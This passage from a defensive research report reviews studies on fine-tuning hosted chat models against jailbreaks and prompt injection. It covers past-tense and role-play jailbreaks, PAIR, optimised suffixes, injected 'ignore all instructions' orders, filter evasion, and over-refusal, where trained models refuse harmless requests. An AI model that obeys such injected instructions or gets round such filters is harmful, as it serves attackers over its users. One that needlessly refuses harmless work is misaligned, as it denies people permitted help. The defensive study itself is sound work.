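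GPT-3.5 generated WildJailbreak's answers, so a company that trained on them would be teaching a newer model to write like an older one. The company could instead have the model it is about to train answer the harmless prompts, then check the replies and correct any needless refusals. It could produce the answers in the ordinary conversations the same way. For these conversations, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used OpenHermes-2.5, a public set of instructions and answers. OpenAI advises making prompts as realistic as possible, so a tutoring company should probably use its own pupils' questions, after searching them for hidden attacks.

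### Choosing the answer to an attack

The easiest answer to produce for a harmful request is a fixed sentence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion paired all 394 of their attacks with the same one-line apology. WildJailbreak contains longer refusals that give reasons, and the disguised versions of a request have the same refusal as the plain version. A company that did the same would need only one refusal per harmful request, however many disguised versions it included.

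Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, compared several styles of answer. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The requests stayed the same throughout, while the researchers rewrote the answers. Some versions had only a stock refusal, some had only the reasons for refusing, and some had both. A further version had reasons that named the requested action, so that an answer about counterfeit money would say that counterfeiting is illegal. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

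| Answer style in training | Complied with plain harmful requests (two tests) | Properly answered harmless lookalikes (two tests) | Complied with harmful requests in jailbreak-style tests (average of four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% | 25% |
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% | 21% |
| One of 15 refusals, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 55%, 55% | – |
| Reasons only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% | 20% |
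| Reasons that name the request | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% | – |

The style of answer had little effect on how often Llama complied with jailbreaks, but a large effect on how often it refused harmless questions. With Mistral-7B, reasons also helped against jailbreaks: it complied with 27% of them after training on stock refusals alone and 15% after training on reasons alone. General ability hardly changed with the style of answer.

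Kim and Kim's explanation is that a repeated opening makes it easy for the model to connect refusal with particular words. To test this, they added the stock refusal only to training answers where the request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. Even putting the same polite thank-you before every set of reasons lowered the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered from 71% to 44%.

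Mistral complied with more plain harmful requests when its training replies left out the stock refusal. It complied with 6% and 8% of them after training on reasons that named the request, compared with 1% and 0% after training on a stock refusal followed by reasons. That trade-off might be unacceptable for a children's tutor. Leaving out the stock refusal can also inflate the measured attack success rate, because a judge that searches for refusal phrases would count a reply with only reasons as a successful attack.

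These were base models with no earlier refusal training, and the harmful requests in the file were plain ones. A hosted chat model already has its own way of refusing, which a few hundred examples might not change. A company can try the styles before paying for training by putting a few example answers in the prompt. Kim and Kim did this without any fine-tuning and found the same pattern.

A safe partial answer gives whatever help is harmless and leaves out the rest. If a pupil asks for an explosive recipe under the pretext of a history essay, the tutor could explain how gunpowder changed sieges without saying how to make it. OpenAI has moved toward such answers in its own training, using refusal training for o3 and "safe-completion" training for GPT-5 Thinking, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The two models also differ in architecture, data and ability, so OpenAI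 ran a second, controlled comparison in which only the safety training changed. Neither comparison involved a customer's file of prewritten answers, and there seems to be no published test of partial answers on a hosted service.

Partial answers take a lot of work to write, because someone has to decide in each case where the harmless part ends, and a mistake trains the model to give harmful help. It seems reasonable to reserve them for requests with a plausible innocent purpose. For the other attacks, Kim and Kim's results support answering with reasons that mention what was requested. A company that also wants an explicit refusal should vary the refusal's wording, and could put it at the end of the answer, where it caused fewer false refusals than at the beginning.

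### The mixing formula and the cost

Suppose the file has n attacks and the company wants them to make up a share p of it. The whole file must then have n/p records, so the number of other records is

$$m = \frac{n}{p} - n = \frac{n(1-p)}{p}$$

With 500 attacks and an adversarial share of 5%, m is 500 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 9,500. That total includes both the harmless lookalikes and the ordinary conversations, but the formula does not set the ratio between them. In the main WildJailbreak experiment, the training data was 20% harmful requests, 20% lookalikes and 60% general instructions.

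Small changes in the adversarial share greatly change the size of the file. Wang and colleagues trained three models at shares of 11%, 15% and 16%. If each used all 3,725 attacks, the 16% file needed about 19,600 other records and the 11% file about 30,100. The researchers found that models trained at higher shares resisted jailbreaks better but also refused more harmless requests.

Providers usually charge by the training token, counting every token in the file once for each pass through it. A file of 10,000 records averaging 600 tokens contains 6 million tokens, so three passes make 18 million. GPT-4o training cost $25 per million tokens at launch, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), so the job would have cost $450.

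Google Cloud still sells fine-tuning, and now offers it for newer models than the Gemini 2.5 family available in 2025. In late November 2026 it charged $10 per million training tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the same job would cost $180. It would cost $54 on the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and $450 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how the cost of training on 500 attacks depends on the adversarial share, again with 600 tokens per record and three passes.

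| Adversarial share | Other records needed | Training tokens | GPT-4o, 2024 price | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2026 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24,500 | 45 million | $1,125 | $450 |
| 5% | 9,500 | 18 million | $450 | $180 |
| 10% | 4,500 | 9 million | $225 | $90 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4.5 million | $112.50 | $45 |

Some services charge for more than this. Together AI also bills for the tokens in any validation file, multiplied by the number of times it evaluates the model on that file (*Fine-Tuning Pricing*, 2025). Ten evaluations on 500 records of 600 tokens would add 3 million tokens, raising the original bill by a sixth. If the customer runs the finished model on a dedicated endpoint (machines reserved for that customer), Together AI also charges by the minute, even when nobody is using it. In its global region, Google charges the same for using a tuned model as for using the base model. Elsewhere,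 it charges one and a half times as much for some models, which could affect a school service that has to keep its data in one country.

Staff time is likely to cost more than training. Checking 500 attacks and their answers at two minutes per pair takes about 17 hours, which doesn't include the other 9,500 records.

### Setting aside test material

A company has to choose its test questions before training and keep them out of the training file, because it cannot make a model unlearn them afterwards. OpenAI advises customers to hold back examples with roughly the same variety of inputs as the training data. This approach works well when future inputs will resemble past ones, but an attacker will look for different ones.

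The WildJailbreak results show that testing a model on attacks similar to its training data can overstate its robustness. The researchers held back 2,000 disguised attacks made with the same method as the training attacks. Without safety data, their model had an ASR of 71.0% on these and 66.0% on a separate collection of jailbreaks that people had written and shared online. After training on WildJailbreak, the ASR was 1.7% on the held-back attacks and 14.0%, about eight times as high, on the shared jailbreaks. In Wang and colleagues' hosted experiment, too, training stopped attacks similar to those in the file but did not stop an attack that framed the request differently.

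The company should therefore keep whole families of attack out of the training set, such as every role-play or every change of tense, along with some harmful requests in all their disguises. If it has 50 requests, each in ten disguises, it could train on 40 of the requests in eight of the disguises, which gives 320 prompts. Of the remaining 180 prompts, 80 put a new request in a familiar disguise, 80 put a familiar request in a new disguise, and 20 are new in both respects. If the model fails mainly on new disguises, the company needs a wider variety of attacks in the training set. If it fails mainly on new requests, the model may have learned a list of forbidden topics.

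Twenty prompts are too few to show that attacks rarely succeed. Even if all 20 attacks fail and the trials are independent, the true success rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. A company that wants a more precise estimate has to hold back more attacks for testing, which leaves fewer for training.

The most recent attacks are also worth holding back for testing. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and found that the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. This result is for a detector, but new styles of attack could cause the same problem for a fine-tuned chat model.

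Harmless lookalikes need the same separation between training and test data. WildJailbreak's plain lookalikes are based on the categories in XSTest, so a model trained on them may do better on XSTest than on other harmless questions. If the company uses its test results to choose between checkpoints or adversarial shares, it also needs a second set of test prompts that it doesn't use until it has chosen.

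## Training against an attack whose form is known

Defense is easiest when defenders already know what form the attack will take. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this case by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse requests that used their own past-tense attack. Of the few direct tests of hardening through a hosted service, theirs is the simplest to interpret.

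### The past-tense experiment

Their harmful requests came from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request to plan a fake charity with one about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

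Andriushchenko and Flammarion picked 50 of the harmful requests at random for training and kept the other 50 for testing. They trained four copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 394 past-tense attacks, varying only the number of ordinary conversations so that the attacks made up 2%, 5%, 10% or 30% of the file. By the mixing formula, the files must have contained about 19,300, 7,500, 3,500 and 900 ordinary conversations, respectively.

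The researchers tested each copy with the same attack they had used on GPT-4o, again counting one harmful reply in 20 attempts as a success.

Three judges assessed the replies. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10 on how fully it carried out the harmful request. Llama-3 70B, an open-weight model, labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and was instructed to call it unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details. The third judge was a rule that searched for refusal phrases. Each pair of figures in the table shows the ASR for the plain request, then for the past-tense versions.

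| Adversarial share | Over-refusal | GPT-4 judge | Llama-3 70B judge | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3% | 0% → 74% | 0% → 47% | 5% → 73% |
| 2% | 6% | 2% → 24% | 0% → 10% | 12% → 38% |
| 5% | 22% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6% → 2% |
| 10% | 32% | 0% → 2% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 2% |
| 30% | 61% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

At a 5% share, GPT-4 classified none of the answers from 1,000 attempts (20 for each of the 50 requests) as harmful. None of the test requests had appeared in the training file, so the model had learned to refuse new harmful requests in this disguise, not just ones it had memorised. The disguise had previously worked on most of the test requests.

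The small differences between the trained copies mean little because, with 50 test requests, the 2% ASR at a 10% share is a single request. The original model's figures seem to come from all 100 requests, since 47% of 50 is not a whole number. The before-and-after comparison therefore probably does not use exactly the same questions, although this could hardly explain a fall from 74% to zero.

Over-refusal rose at every step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it on the benchmark's 100 harmless requests, using Llama-3 8B to judge whether each reply was a refusal. Going from a 2% share to 5% stopped the attack on the last 12 of the 50 harmful requests, but the model refused 16 more harmless ones. Raising the share from 5% to 30% brought no measurable gain in resistance, and the model refused another 39 harmless requests. The researchers tested nothing between 2% and 5%, where a company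 would probably want to look first.

They argue that the 2% copy is already a good compromise. It refused 6% of the harmless requests and had an ASR of 24% under the past-tense attack, compared with 19% and 27% for Llama-3 8B, their reference point. The difference in over-refusal is large, but the difference in ASR is too small to mean much, and a company whose model still complies with a quarter of harmful requests under this attack may not consider it hardened.

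### How far the judges agree

The attack almost stopped working at a 5% share, as scored by all three judges. Their scores differ more for the 2% copy. Its ASR was lower than the original model's by about two-thirds when scored by GPT-4, four-fifths when scored by Llama-3 70B and half when scored by the rule.

The rule deserves the least weight. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with that vote 90.3% of the time, Llama-3 70B 90.7%, and the rule 56.0%. The rule also flagged 64.2% of the replies the experts considered harmless. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a similar check on 100 replies, in which GPT-4 agreed with human experts 92% of the time and a keyword rule 62%.

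After training at a 2% share, the ASR on plain requests rose from 5% to 12% (six of 50 requests) by the rule. GPT-4 counted only one of the 50 as a success, and Llama-3 70B counted none. Most of the six were probably harmless replies that contained none of the expected phrases, so the rise does not show that the training did damage.

The large gap between the GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B judges on the original model (74% and 47%) is harder to explain, because the two agree with human experts about equally often. One possible reason is that questions about the past draw many general, historical answers, and the Llama judge was explicitly told to treat any answer without specific details as safe. Counting the best of 20 attempts would widen the gap, because a lenient judge would count the attack as successful after a single vague answer.

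Anyone who repeats the test on a newer model will have to compare the results with the Llama figures. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 to shut down in October 2026, while the weights of Llama-3 70B remain public.

### What the design leaves open

The number of attacks stayed at 394, so the experiment cannot show how many a company needs. Fifty might have been enough, or 4,000 might have allowed a lower adversarial share. Lowering the share also meant lengthening the file. The 2% file had 15 times as many records as the 30% file, so the copies differed in the amount of training they received as well as its composition. A company that uses the 5% share with a much smaller or larger file cannot assume it will get the same result.

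The paper reports no results for a copy trained on the ordinary conversations alone. Since even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse, such a copy might have been easier to attack than the original. In that case, training on the 394 attacks protected the model more than the table indicates.

The over-refusal figures come from a fairly crude training file, which paired every attack with the same stock apology. In Kim and Kim's experiments, answers of that style made open-weight models refuse harmless lookalikes more often. The file also contained no harmless lookalikes, such as innocent questions about the past. Better answers and a few hundred lookalikes might have lowered the 22% figure, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the trade-off.

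The researchers did not report how the trained copies treated harmless questions about history. The benchmark's harmless requests don't fill this gap, because they match the harmful ones by topic, not by tense. A model trained to refuse 394 questions about how people used to do things might well refuse to explain how medieval armies made gunpowder. For a history tutor, such refusals would matter more than the refusal rate on the benchmark.

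The test also favoured the defence, because the attacks were of the same kind as those in training. The 20 attempts were separate rewordings, and no attacker read the failed replies and tried something different. The researchers did not even try the future tense on the trained copies, although it had an ASR of 25% against the original model by the GPT-4 judge. Other attacks were stronger still. Chao and colleagues had tested an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with PAIR, which revises its attack after each reply, and measured an ASR of 71%. An attack that combines a handwritten template with a random search for a useful string of text reached 93%. The past-tense experiment therefore leaves open whether the training carries over to unfamiliar disguises. (Even for the past tense, no successes on 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.)

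### Why a few hundred examples were enough

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the attack's original success to mismatched generalisation. They note that refusal training in English often carries over to other languages, and suggest this is because models represent an idea similarly across languages. Models may represent past and present tense differently, because the difference affects meaning. If so, training would need to include refusals in both tenses.

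The results fit this explanation. GPT-4 judged that the original model refused all the plain requests, so the model could recognise the harmful topics. A few hundred examples trained it to refuse harmful requests despite a change of tense, and this carried over to requests it had not seen in training.

But the model seems to have learned something broader as well, because at a 5% share it refused seven times as many of the benchmark's harmless requests. Learning only to disregard tense should have left that number about the same. Some of the fall in ASR may therefore come from a general reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects. The experiment cannot separate such reluctance from a better grasp of past-tense questions, but a test on harmless historical and present-day questions could.

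### Marking the user's text with tags

Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to defend against a related attack, prompt injection, before anyone tried it against jailbreaks. Prompt injection targets software that passes outside text to a model, such as a program that summarises customer reviews. The attacker hides an instruction in the text, and the model follows it instead of the developer's instruction. The attacker may only want the model to print a particular word, so an injection can succeed without producing anything a provider would forbid.

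In *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) describe a 2022 experiment in which they wrapped the user's text in a pair of tags and trained GPT-3 models to treat everything between the tags as material to work on. In one training example, the developer's instruction was to correct the grammar of a passage that ended with an order to ignore all instructions and print a hateful sentence. The target answer corrected the grammar of the whole passage, including the order.

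The training data covered translation, grammar correction, sentiment analysis and summarising. For the tests, the researchers combined 35 developer instructions with several versions of two attacks, making 1,260 variations. The attacker tries to make the model print a chosen phrase in goal hijacking, and reveal the developer's instruction in prompt leaking. An attack counted as a success if the output was close enough, letter by letter, to the text the attacker wanted.

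After training, the success rate of goal hijacking fell from 26% to 0% on Ada, the smallest model, from 31% to 0% on Babbage, and from 18% to 0% on Curie. The paper's abstract gives 31% as the rate for GPT-3 models in general, but this is the figure for Babbage alone. Prompt leaking succeeded 2.86% of the time on Ada both before and after training, and never on Babbage or Curie.

These results are weaker evidence for training than they look. The researchers added the tags to the prompts when testing the fine-tuned models, so the tags alone could account for some of the improvement. OpenAI's service also required them to start from a base GPT-3 model, one trained only to continue text. Base models are worse at following any instructions, which may explain some of the drop in vulnerability from the original models. The paper gives no figures for how well the fine-tuned models still did their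 ordinary tasks. In 2025, Sandoval and colleagues called their original confidence in such training "overly optimistic" and wrote that the training generalises poorly to new kinds of attack.

Plain tags are also weak because an attacker who guesses the closing tag can type it and then add an instruction where the developer's words normally appear. AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025) describes later defences that reserve special tokens to separate the instruction from the data. Customers of a hosted service can put tags in a training file but generally cannot add new tokens to the model. Their best substitute is software that deletes anything resembling a tag from the user's text before sending it to the model.

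### Models trained for a single task

In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) went further and removed the developer's instruction altogether. An application normally sends a model M the developer's prompt P followed by some data D, such as a set of reviews. The researchers collected harmless inputs D₁ to Dₙ for one task and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as M, produce an answer to each. They then trained a base model F to go straight from the data to the answer:

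$$R_i = M(P + D_i), \qquad F(D_i) \approx R_i$$

Once trained, F receives only the data. Its fine-tuning examples contain no instructions, so it should have little tendency to treat text in its input as one. Jatmo is not adversarial training, because the fine-tuning file contains no attacks.

For F, Piet and colleagues used davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI then let customers fine-tune. They built models for seven tasks, including translation, summarising news and spotting toxic comments, with 400 training examples for each. They attacked these models with the ten general-purpose injections from a public competition that worked best on GPT-3.5 Turbo, plus three more they wrote for each task. They placed each injection at the start, in the middle and at the end of every test input. The attacker aimed to make the model output only a single word.

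The researchers reported only the most successful injection for each task and position. These injections succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Against the Jatmo models, they succeeded 0% of the time in all but two cases: 2% for injections at the end of the input when summarising reviews, and 1% for injections at the start when summarising news. The quality of the Jatmo models' ordinary answers stayed within 2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

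The method needs little data. The review summariser matched GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on ten examples, and the news summariser did so after 100. A developer who has no collection of real inputs can start from one real example and have GPT-4 invent the rest. Models trained on 800 invented inputs reached 96% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's quality.

The researchers chose the competition injections because they had worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo, not against Jatmo. They also defined a successful attack strictly, so a model that did its task and then added the attacker's word would have counted as resisting the attack. They checked the news task by hand and found only four of these partial successes in 3,900 attempts.

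Suri and McCrae (2025) tested the method more severely in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. They trained three open-weight base models to summarise sets of three beauty-product reviews, using 1,500 examples with summaries by GPT-3.5. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same examples through OpenAI's service. To attack the models, they adapted HouYi, a framework that combines and alters pieces of injected text to find versions that work. They used 72 prompts to try to make each model add a word to the end of its summary and 72 to make it reveal the date.

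The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Added the word | Revealed the date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.29 | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.33 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.43 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

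The base models were much harder to hijack than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but far from immune. Suri and McCrae found that they still tended to follow commands such as "append" and "rewrite", presumably because the web text they were originally trained on contains many tutorials. Attacks in mixed languages sometimes worked, and programming terms could make a model write code instead of a summary.

These rates are not directly comparable with the near-zero rates in the original study. Suri and McCrae used different models, and they counted an attack as successful if the chosen word appeared at the end of an otherwise normal summary, which Piet and colleagues would have counted as a failure. Still, the re-test shows that a base model can retain some tendency to follow instructions, and that an attacker who tries enough variations can find it.

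Suri and McCrae also see a trade-off in the table, with better summarisers being easier to hijack. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only four models. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference summaries, which favours GPT-3.5 Turbo because the summary score measures shared wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also the only one of the four that had already learned to follow instructions, which could explain its vulnerability regardless of how well it summarises.

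The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo matters most to customers of hosted services, who can usually train only models that already follow instructions. Piet and colleagues had predicted that their method would fail on such a model, and training on 1,500 examples of one narrow task did nothing to stop it from obeying injected instructions. The training file contained no attacks, so the result does not rule out protecting an instruction-following model through fine-tuning, but it does suggest that a company should not count on protection as a side effect of training for its own task.

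Developers can no longer train models with Jatmo on OpenAI's service. OpenAI stopped accepting new training jobs for davinci-002 in October 2024 and scheduled the existing fine-tuned copies for removal two years later. Piet and colleagues had urged providers to keep base models available for fine-tuning. Using the method now requires an open-weight base model.

### Why a fixed task is easier to defend

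When a model has only one task, the developer knows the right response to every input, including an attack. A translation model told to ignore its instructions should translate that order into French. It does not have to work out who wrote the text or whether the request is harmful. Jatmo's training file therefore needed no attacks, while a file for hardening a general assistant needs examples of each way an attack can be disguised.

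A general assistant has to follow instructions from its users, and in a jailbreak the attacker is one of those users. Putting tags around the user's text would not help, because harmless and harmful requests would arrive between the same tags. The assistant has to tell them apart by what they ask for, which can differ only slightly. A question about how people once made explosives could come from a student writing an essay or from someone who wants to make explosives. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rising over-refusal reflects this difficulty, which a model that only translates or sorts text does not face.

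A fixed task does not make a model safe in every respect. Piet and colleagues say that Jatmo is not designed to prevent jailbreaks, and a base model has had no refusal training. A translation model given instructions for making a weapon would be doing its task by translating them. Checking the output also has limits. A program can reject any answer from a sentiment classifier other than "positive" or "negative", but an attacker may still be able to make the classifier choose the wrong one.

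A tutoring company could use single-task models for parts of its product, such as sorting questions by subject or summarising a chapter that a pupil uploads. The summarising model would then be less likely to follow an instruction hidden in the chapter. The part that talks to pupils would still be a general assistant, which the company would have to train against jailbreaks one disguise at a time, unless training on some disguises also protects against others.

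## Attacks the training set did not contain

Two experiments on OpenAI's service tested hardened models against attacks unlike those in the training file. In both, training stopped familiar attacks much better than unfamiliar ones.

### One forbidden subject

To make the defender's problem as narrow as possible, Wang and colleagues required only that GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse to help make a bomb and keep all its other abilities. They judged the replies themselves, with at least two researchers agreeing on borderline cases. An attack counted as successful only if the reply added accurate, specific technical details that the attacker had not supplied and a middle-school pupil could build a lethal device from the result. They avoided an automatic judge because a defender could use the same judge as a filter and guarantee a perfect score.

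They built the training attacks from a part of HarmBench that its creators had set aside for development. They ran all the benchmark's black-box methods (those that don't need the model's weights) to produce prompts that jailbroke models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They paired every attack in the training file with the same one-sentence refusal. To create harmless prompts that resembled attacks, they rewrote ordinary requests using 40 persuasion techniques and had GPT-4 make attacks harmless by changing as few words as possible.

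The table shows the three files, with rounded counts. The 11% file contained only about 2,200 of the 3,725 attacks, so it needed about 16,200 other records instead of the 30,100 required for the full set.

| Adversarial share | Attacks | Ordinary instructions | Harmless lookalikes | ASR on HarmBench test requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2,200 | 10,000 | 6,200 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
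| 15% | 3,700 | 13,300 | 7,400 | 0.55% | 2.7% |
| 16% | 3,700 | 16,200 | 3,800 | 0.39% | 4.3% |

The ASR column comes from 12,077 prompts and HarmBench's automatic judge. It mostly measures how the models handle new requests that use jailbreak techniques from the training set. The figures may also be slightly too low, because the researchers picked these three models for their balance between this ASR and the refusal rate.

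The 15% and 16% training files contained the same number of attacks, but the 16% file had about half as many harmless prompts that resembled attacks. That is a more likely reason for its higher refusal rate than the small difference in adversarial share. The researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases and ignored any reply containing "but" or "however", so they would have missed many partial refusals. Their appendix on training includes no refusal rate for the original model and no test of general ability, so the training's drawbacks are largely unknown.

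### Familiar attacks and unfamiliar ones

The researchers then attacked the three trained copies with requests about bombs. This table gives the ASR according to the human judges.

| Attack | Original GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% copy | 15% copy | 16% copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 321 collected jailbreaks | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reframed question | 100% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
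| Optimised suffix | 100% | 97% | 51% | 0% |

The original model's low rates in the first two rows reflect the strict definition of success. For PAIR, the improvement is clearer in the results from the researchers' automatic classifier, which flagged 338 replies from the original model as harmful and only one from the three trained copies combined. That one was a false alarm. The training therefore worked against some adaptation, but PAIR's attacks resemble those in the training file, and the researchers did not find the result surprising.

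The reframed question asked about an unusual kind of bomb as a problem for society, without role play or strange characters. All seven OpenAI and Anthropic models without the hardening training gave dangerous help at least 20% of the time, and GPT-4o did so every time. Training reduced the risk. The three trained copies together gave dangerous help in 40% of trials, about as often as Claude 3 Opus.

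The results don't establish that the 11% copy is the safest against this question. The researchers graded ten replies for each untrained model and seem to have done the same for the trained copies, so the rates of 10%, 50% and 60% probably represent one, five and six replies. With ten trials, one success is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the 11% and 16% copies were equally vulnerable, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 6% of the time, and five successes are practically indistinguishable from six.

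Sampling more replies to the same question would not fully solve the problem. It would show how much a model's answers vary by chance, but the copies might rank differently if the question were worded another way. The researchers also adjusted the question by hand for each untrained model, and it is unclear whether all the trained copies received the same version.

For the suffix attack, the researchers appended 40 tokens to a request. At each position in turn, they tried 512 replacements and kept the one that made the model most likely to open its reply with "Sure". They went through the whole suffix up to four times. This attack requires the model's next-token probabilities, which a tutoring company's pupils would not normally see.

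The 16% copy never gave dangerous help under the suffix attack, while the 15% copy did about half the time. Their adversarial shares were almost the same, so that probably doesn't explain the difference. The number of lookalikes might explain it, or luck in training or in the search for a suffix. The 16% copy also produced one borderline answer, and Wang and colleagues thought that further tuning of the attack could break it. Its 0% result therefore shows only that one search failed, not that no suffix works.

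The paper's main text says the training attacks included requests about bombs, but the more detailed appendix says they did not. If the appendix is right, the model learned to refuse requests about a new subject when they were disguised in familiar ways, much as the past-tense model refused new requests. That would help a company that cannot list every harmful request in advance, but it would not protect against an attacker who disguises a request in a new way.

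### Filters in the same experiment

Wang and colleagues also tested six filters, each a language model that read either the reply or the whole conversation. Each filter estimates the probability that the text is harmful and blocks the reply if that probability exceeds a threshold chosen by the defender. The researchers set each threshold low enough to block every successful attack, then measured the share of harmless requests the filter would also block. They considered a filter broken if that share exceeded 5%.

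| Filter | Collected jailbreaks | PAIR | Reframed question | Prompt injection | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short prompt | 0% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| Llama Guard 2, full prompt | 0% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench filter on Mistral | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% | 100% |
| HarmBench filter on Llama 2 | 0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% | 30.6% |
| HarmBench filter on GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | Not tested |
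| Researchers' filter on GPT-4o | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

This measure is harsh, because a single attack that a filter rates as completely harmless raises its score to 100%. The researchers' own filter scored 100% because it missed one of the 321 collected jailbreaks and, since it gives only a yes-or-no verdict, had no threshold to tighten. At its normal setting, it would have blocked the other 320 and very few harmless requests.

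The paper's filter asks GPT-4o to reason through a checklist about the conversation. It converts the conversation to capital letters and places it between randomly named tags, so that an attacker cannot easily fake the end of the text under review. A separate program blocks the reply if GPT-4o's verdict doesn't follow the required format. These precautions matter because one attack, a prompt injection, made the chat model write a reply that looked like part of the filter's instructions. The attack completely defeated the HarmBench filter running on GPT-4o, although that filter had done well against the other attacks.

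The researchers' filter also had an advantage on the reframed question. They had improved its instructions using six workable attacks from a public contest to break it, which drew over 3,000 attempts. One of the six had the same theme as the reframed question. The HarmBench filter on GPT-4o is therefore better evidence that a filter can stop that question at little cost. A company with a hardened model could use a filter to catch attacks its training missed, although it would need to test the two together.

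### Safety training in ten languages

The second hosted experiment began with a different weakness, which was to harmful requests in languages other than English. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, collected 315 harmful requests in English and had native speakers translate them into nine languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They sent the requests to ChatGPT, using a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the English requests and an average of 10.2% of the translated ones, with a rate of 28.3% for Bengali.

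They then put each request inside a well-known English role-play jailbreak, chosen because it had the most votes on a website for sharing such prompts. The unsafe rate rose to 72.1% in English and averaged 80.9% in the other languages. In this test, the jailbreak raised the unsafe rate much more than translation did. GPT-4 judged all the replies after Google Translate translated them into English. In a smaller trial, its judgments had closely matched those of human judges.

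To make the model safer, the researchers had it write its own training data, a method they called Self-Defence. If M is the model, D₀ a few English examples written in advance, and ℓ one of the nine other languages, the steps are

$$D_{\text{en}} = M(D_0), \qquad D_\ell = M(D_{\text{en}},\,\ell), \qquad D = D_{\text{en}} \cup \bigcup_{\ell} D_\ell$$

The model first generates more English examples in the style of D₀. Some pair an unsafe request with an explanation of why it is inappropriate, and others pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer. The model then translates these examples into each language, and OpenAI's service fine-tunes the model on the combined set D.

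The researchers used 50 English examples, of which 15 were unsafe. Translation turned these into 500 pairs, 150 of them unsafe, and the model trained on them for three epochs. (Anyone reusing the method should avoid copying the published algorithm literally. It adds each translation to the set before translating the whole set again, which would double the data nine times and produce 25,600 pairs.)

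After training, the average unsafe rate outside English fell by about three-fifths for plain requests, from 10.19% to 3.95%. With the jailbreak, it fell by only about a quarter, from 80.92% to 60.00%.

The jailbreak somewhat resembled the training data, since the instructions for generating unsafe requests called for attempts to manipulate the model and gave playing an unrestricted assistant as an example. Still, the training file was built from only 15 unsafe requests, and translating them added languages but no new kinds of attack.

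### Adding more unsafe examples

Deng and colleagues also varied the share of unsafe pairs. They tested safety on 30 requests in each language, and usefulness on two sets of 180 multilingual questions. The XNLI questions test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the X-CSQA questions test common sense.

| Unsafe pairs in the file | Safe replies to plain requests | Safe replies with the jailbreak | Correct on XNLI | Correct on X-CSQA |
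|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 37% | 40% | 53% |
| 30% | 93% | 34% | 40% | 43% |
| 70% | 95% | 69% | 32% | 50% |
| 100% | 98% | 84% | 23% | 47% |

At 30%, the share used in the main experiment, the unsafe examples improved the replies to plain requests but gave no visible benefit against the jailbreak. Before training, ChatGPT gave safe replies to only about 18% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 37% for the copy trained only on harmless pairs. Fine-tuning on harmless pairs may have made the model less willing to play the role, or the 30 sampled requests may have been easier than average. If the fine-tuning itself caused the difference, the 150 unsafe pairs explain less of the fall from 81% to 60% in the main test than they appear to.

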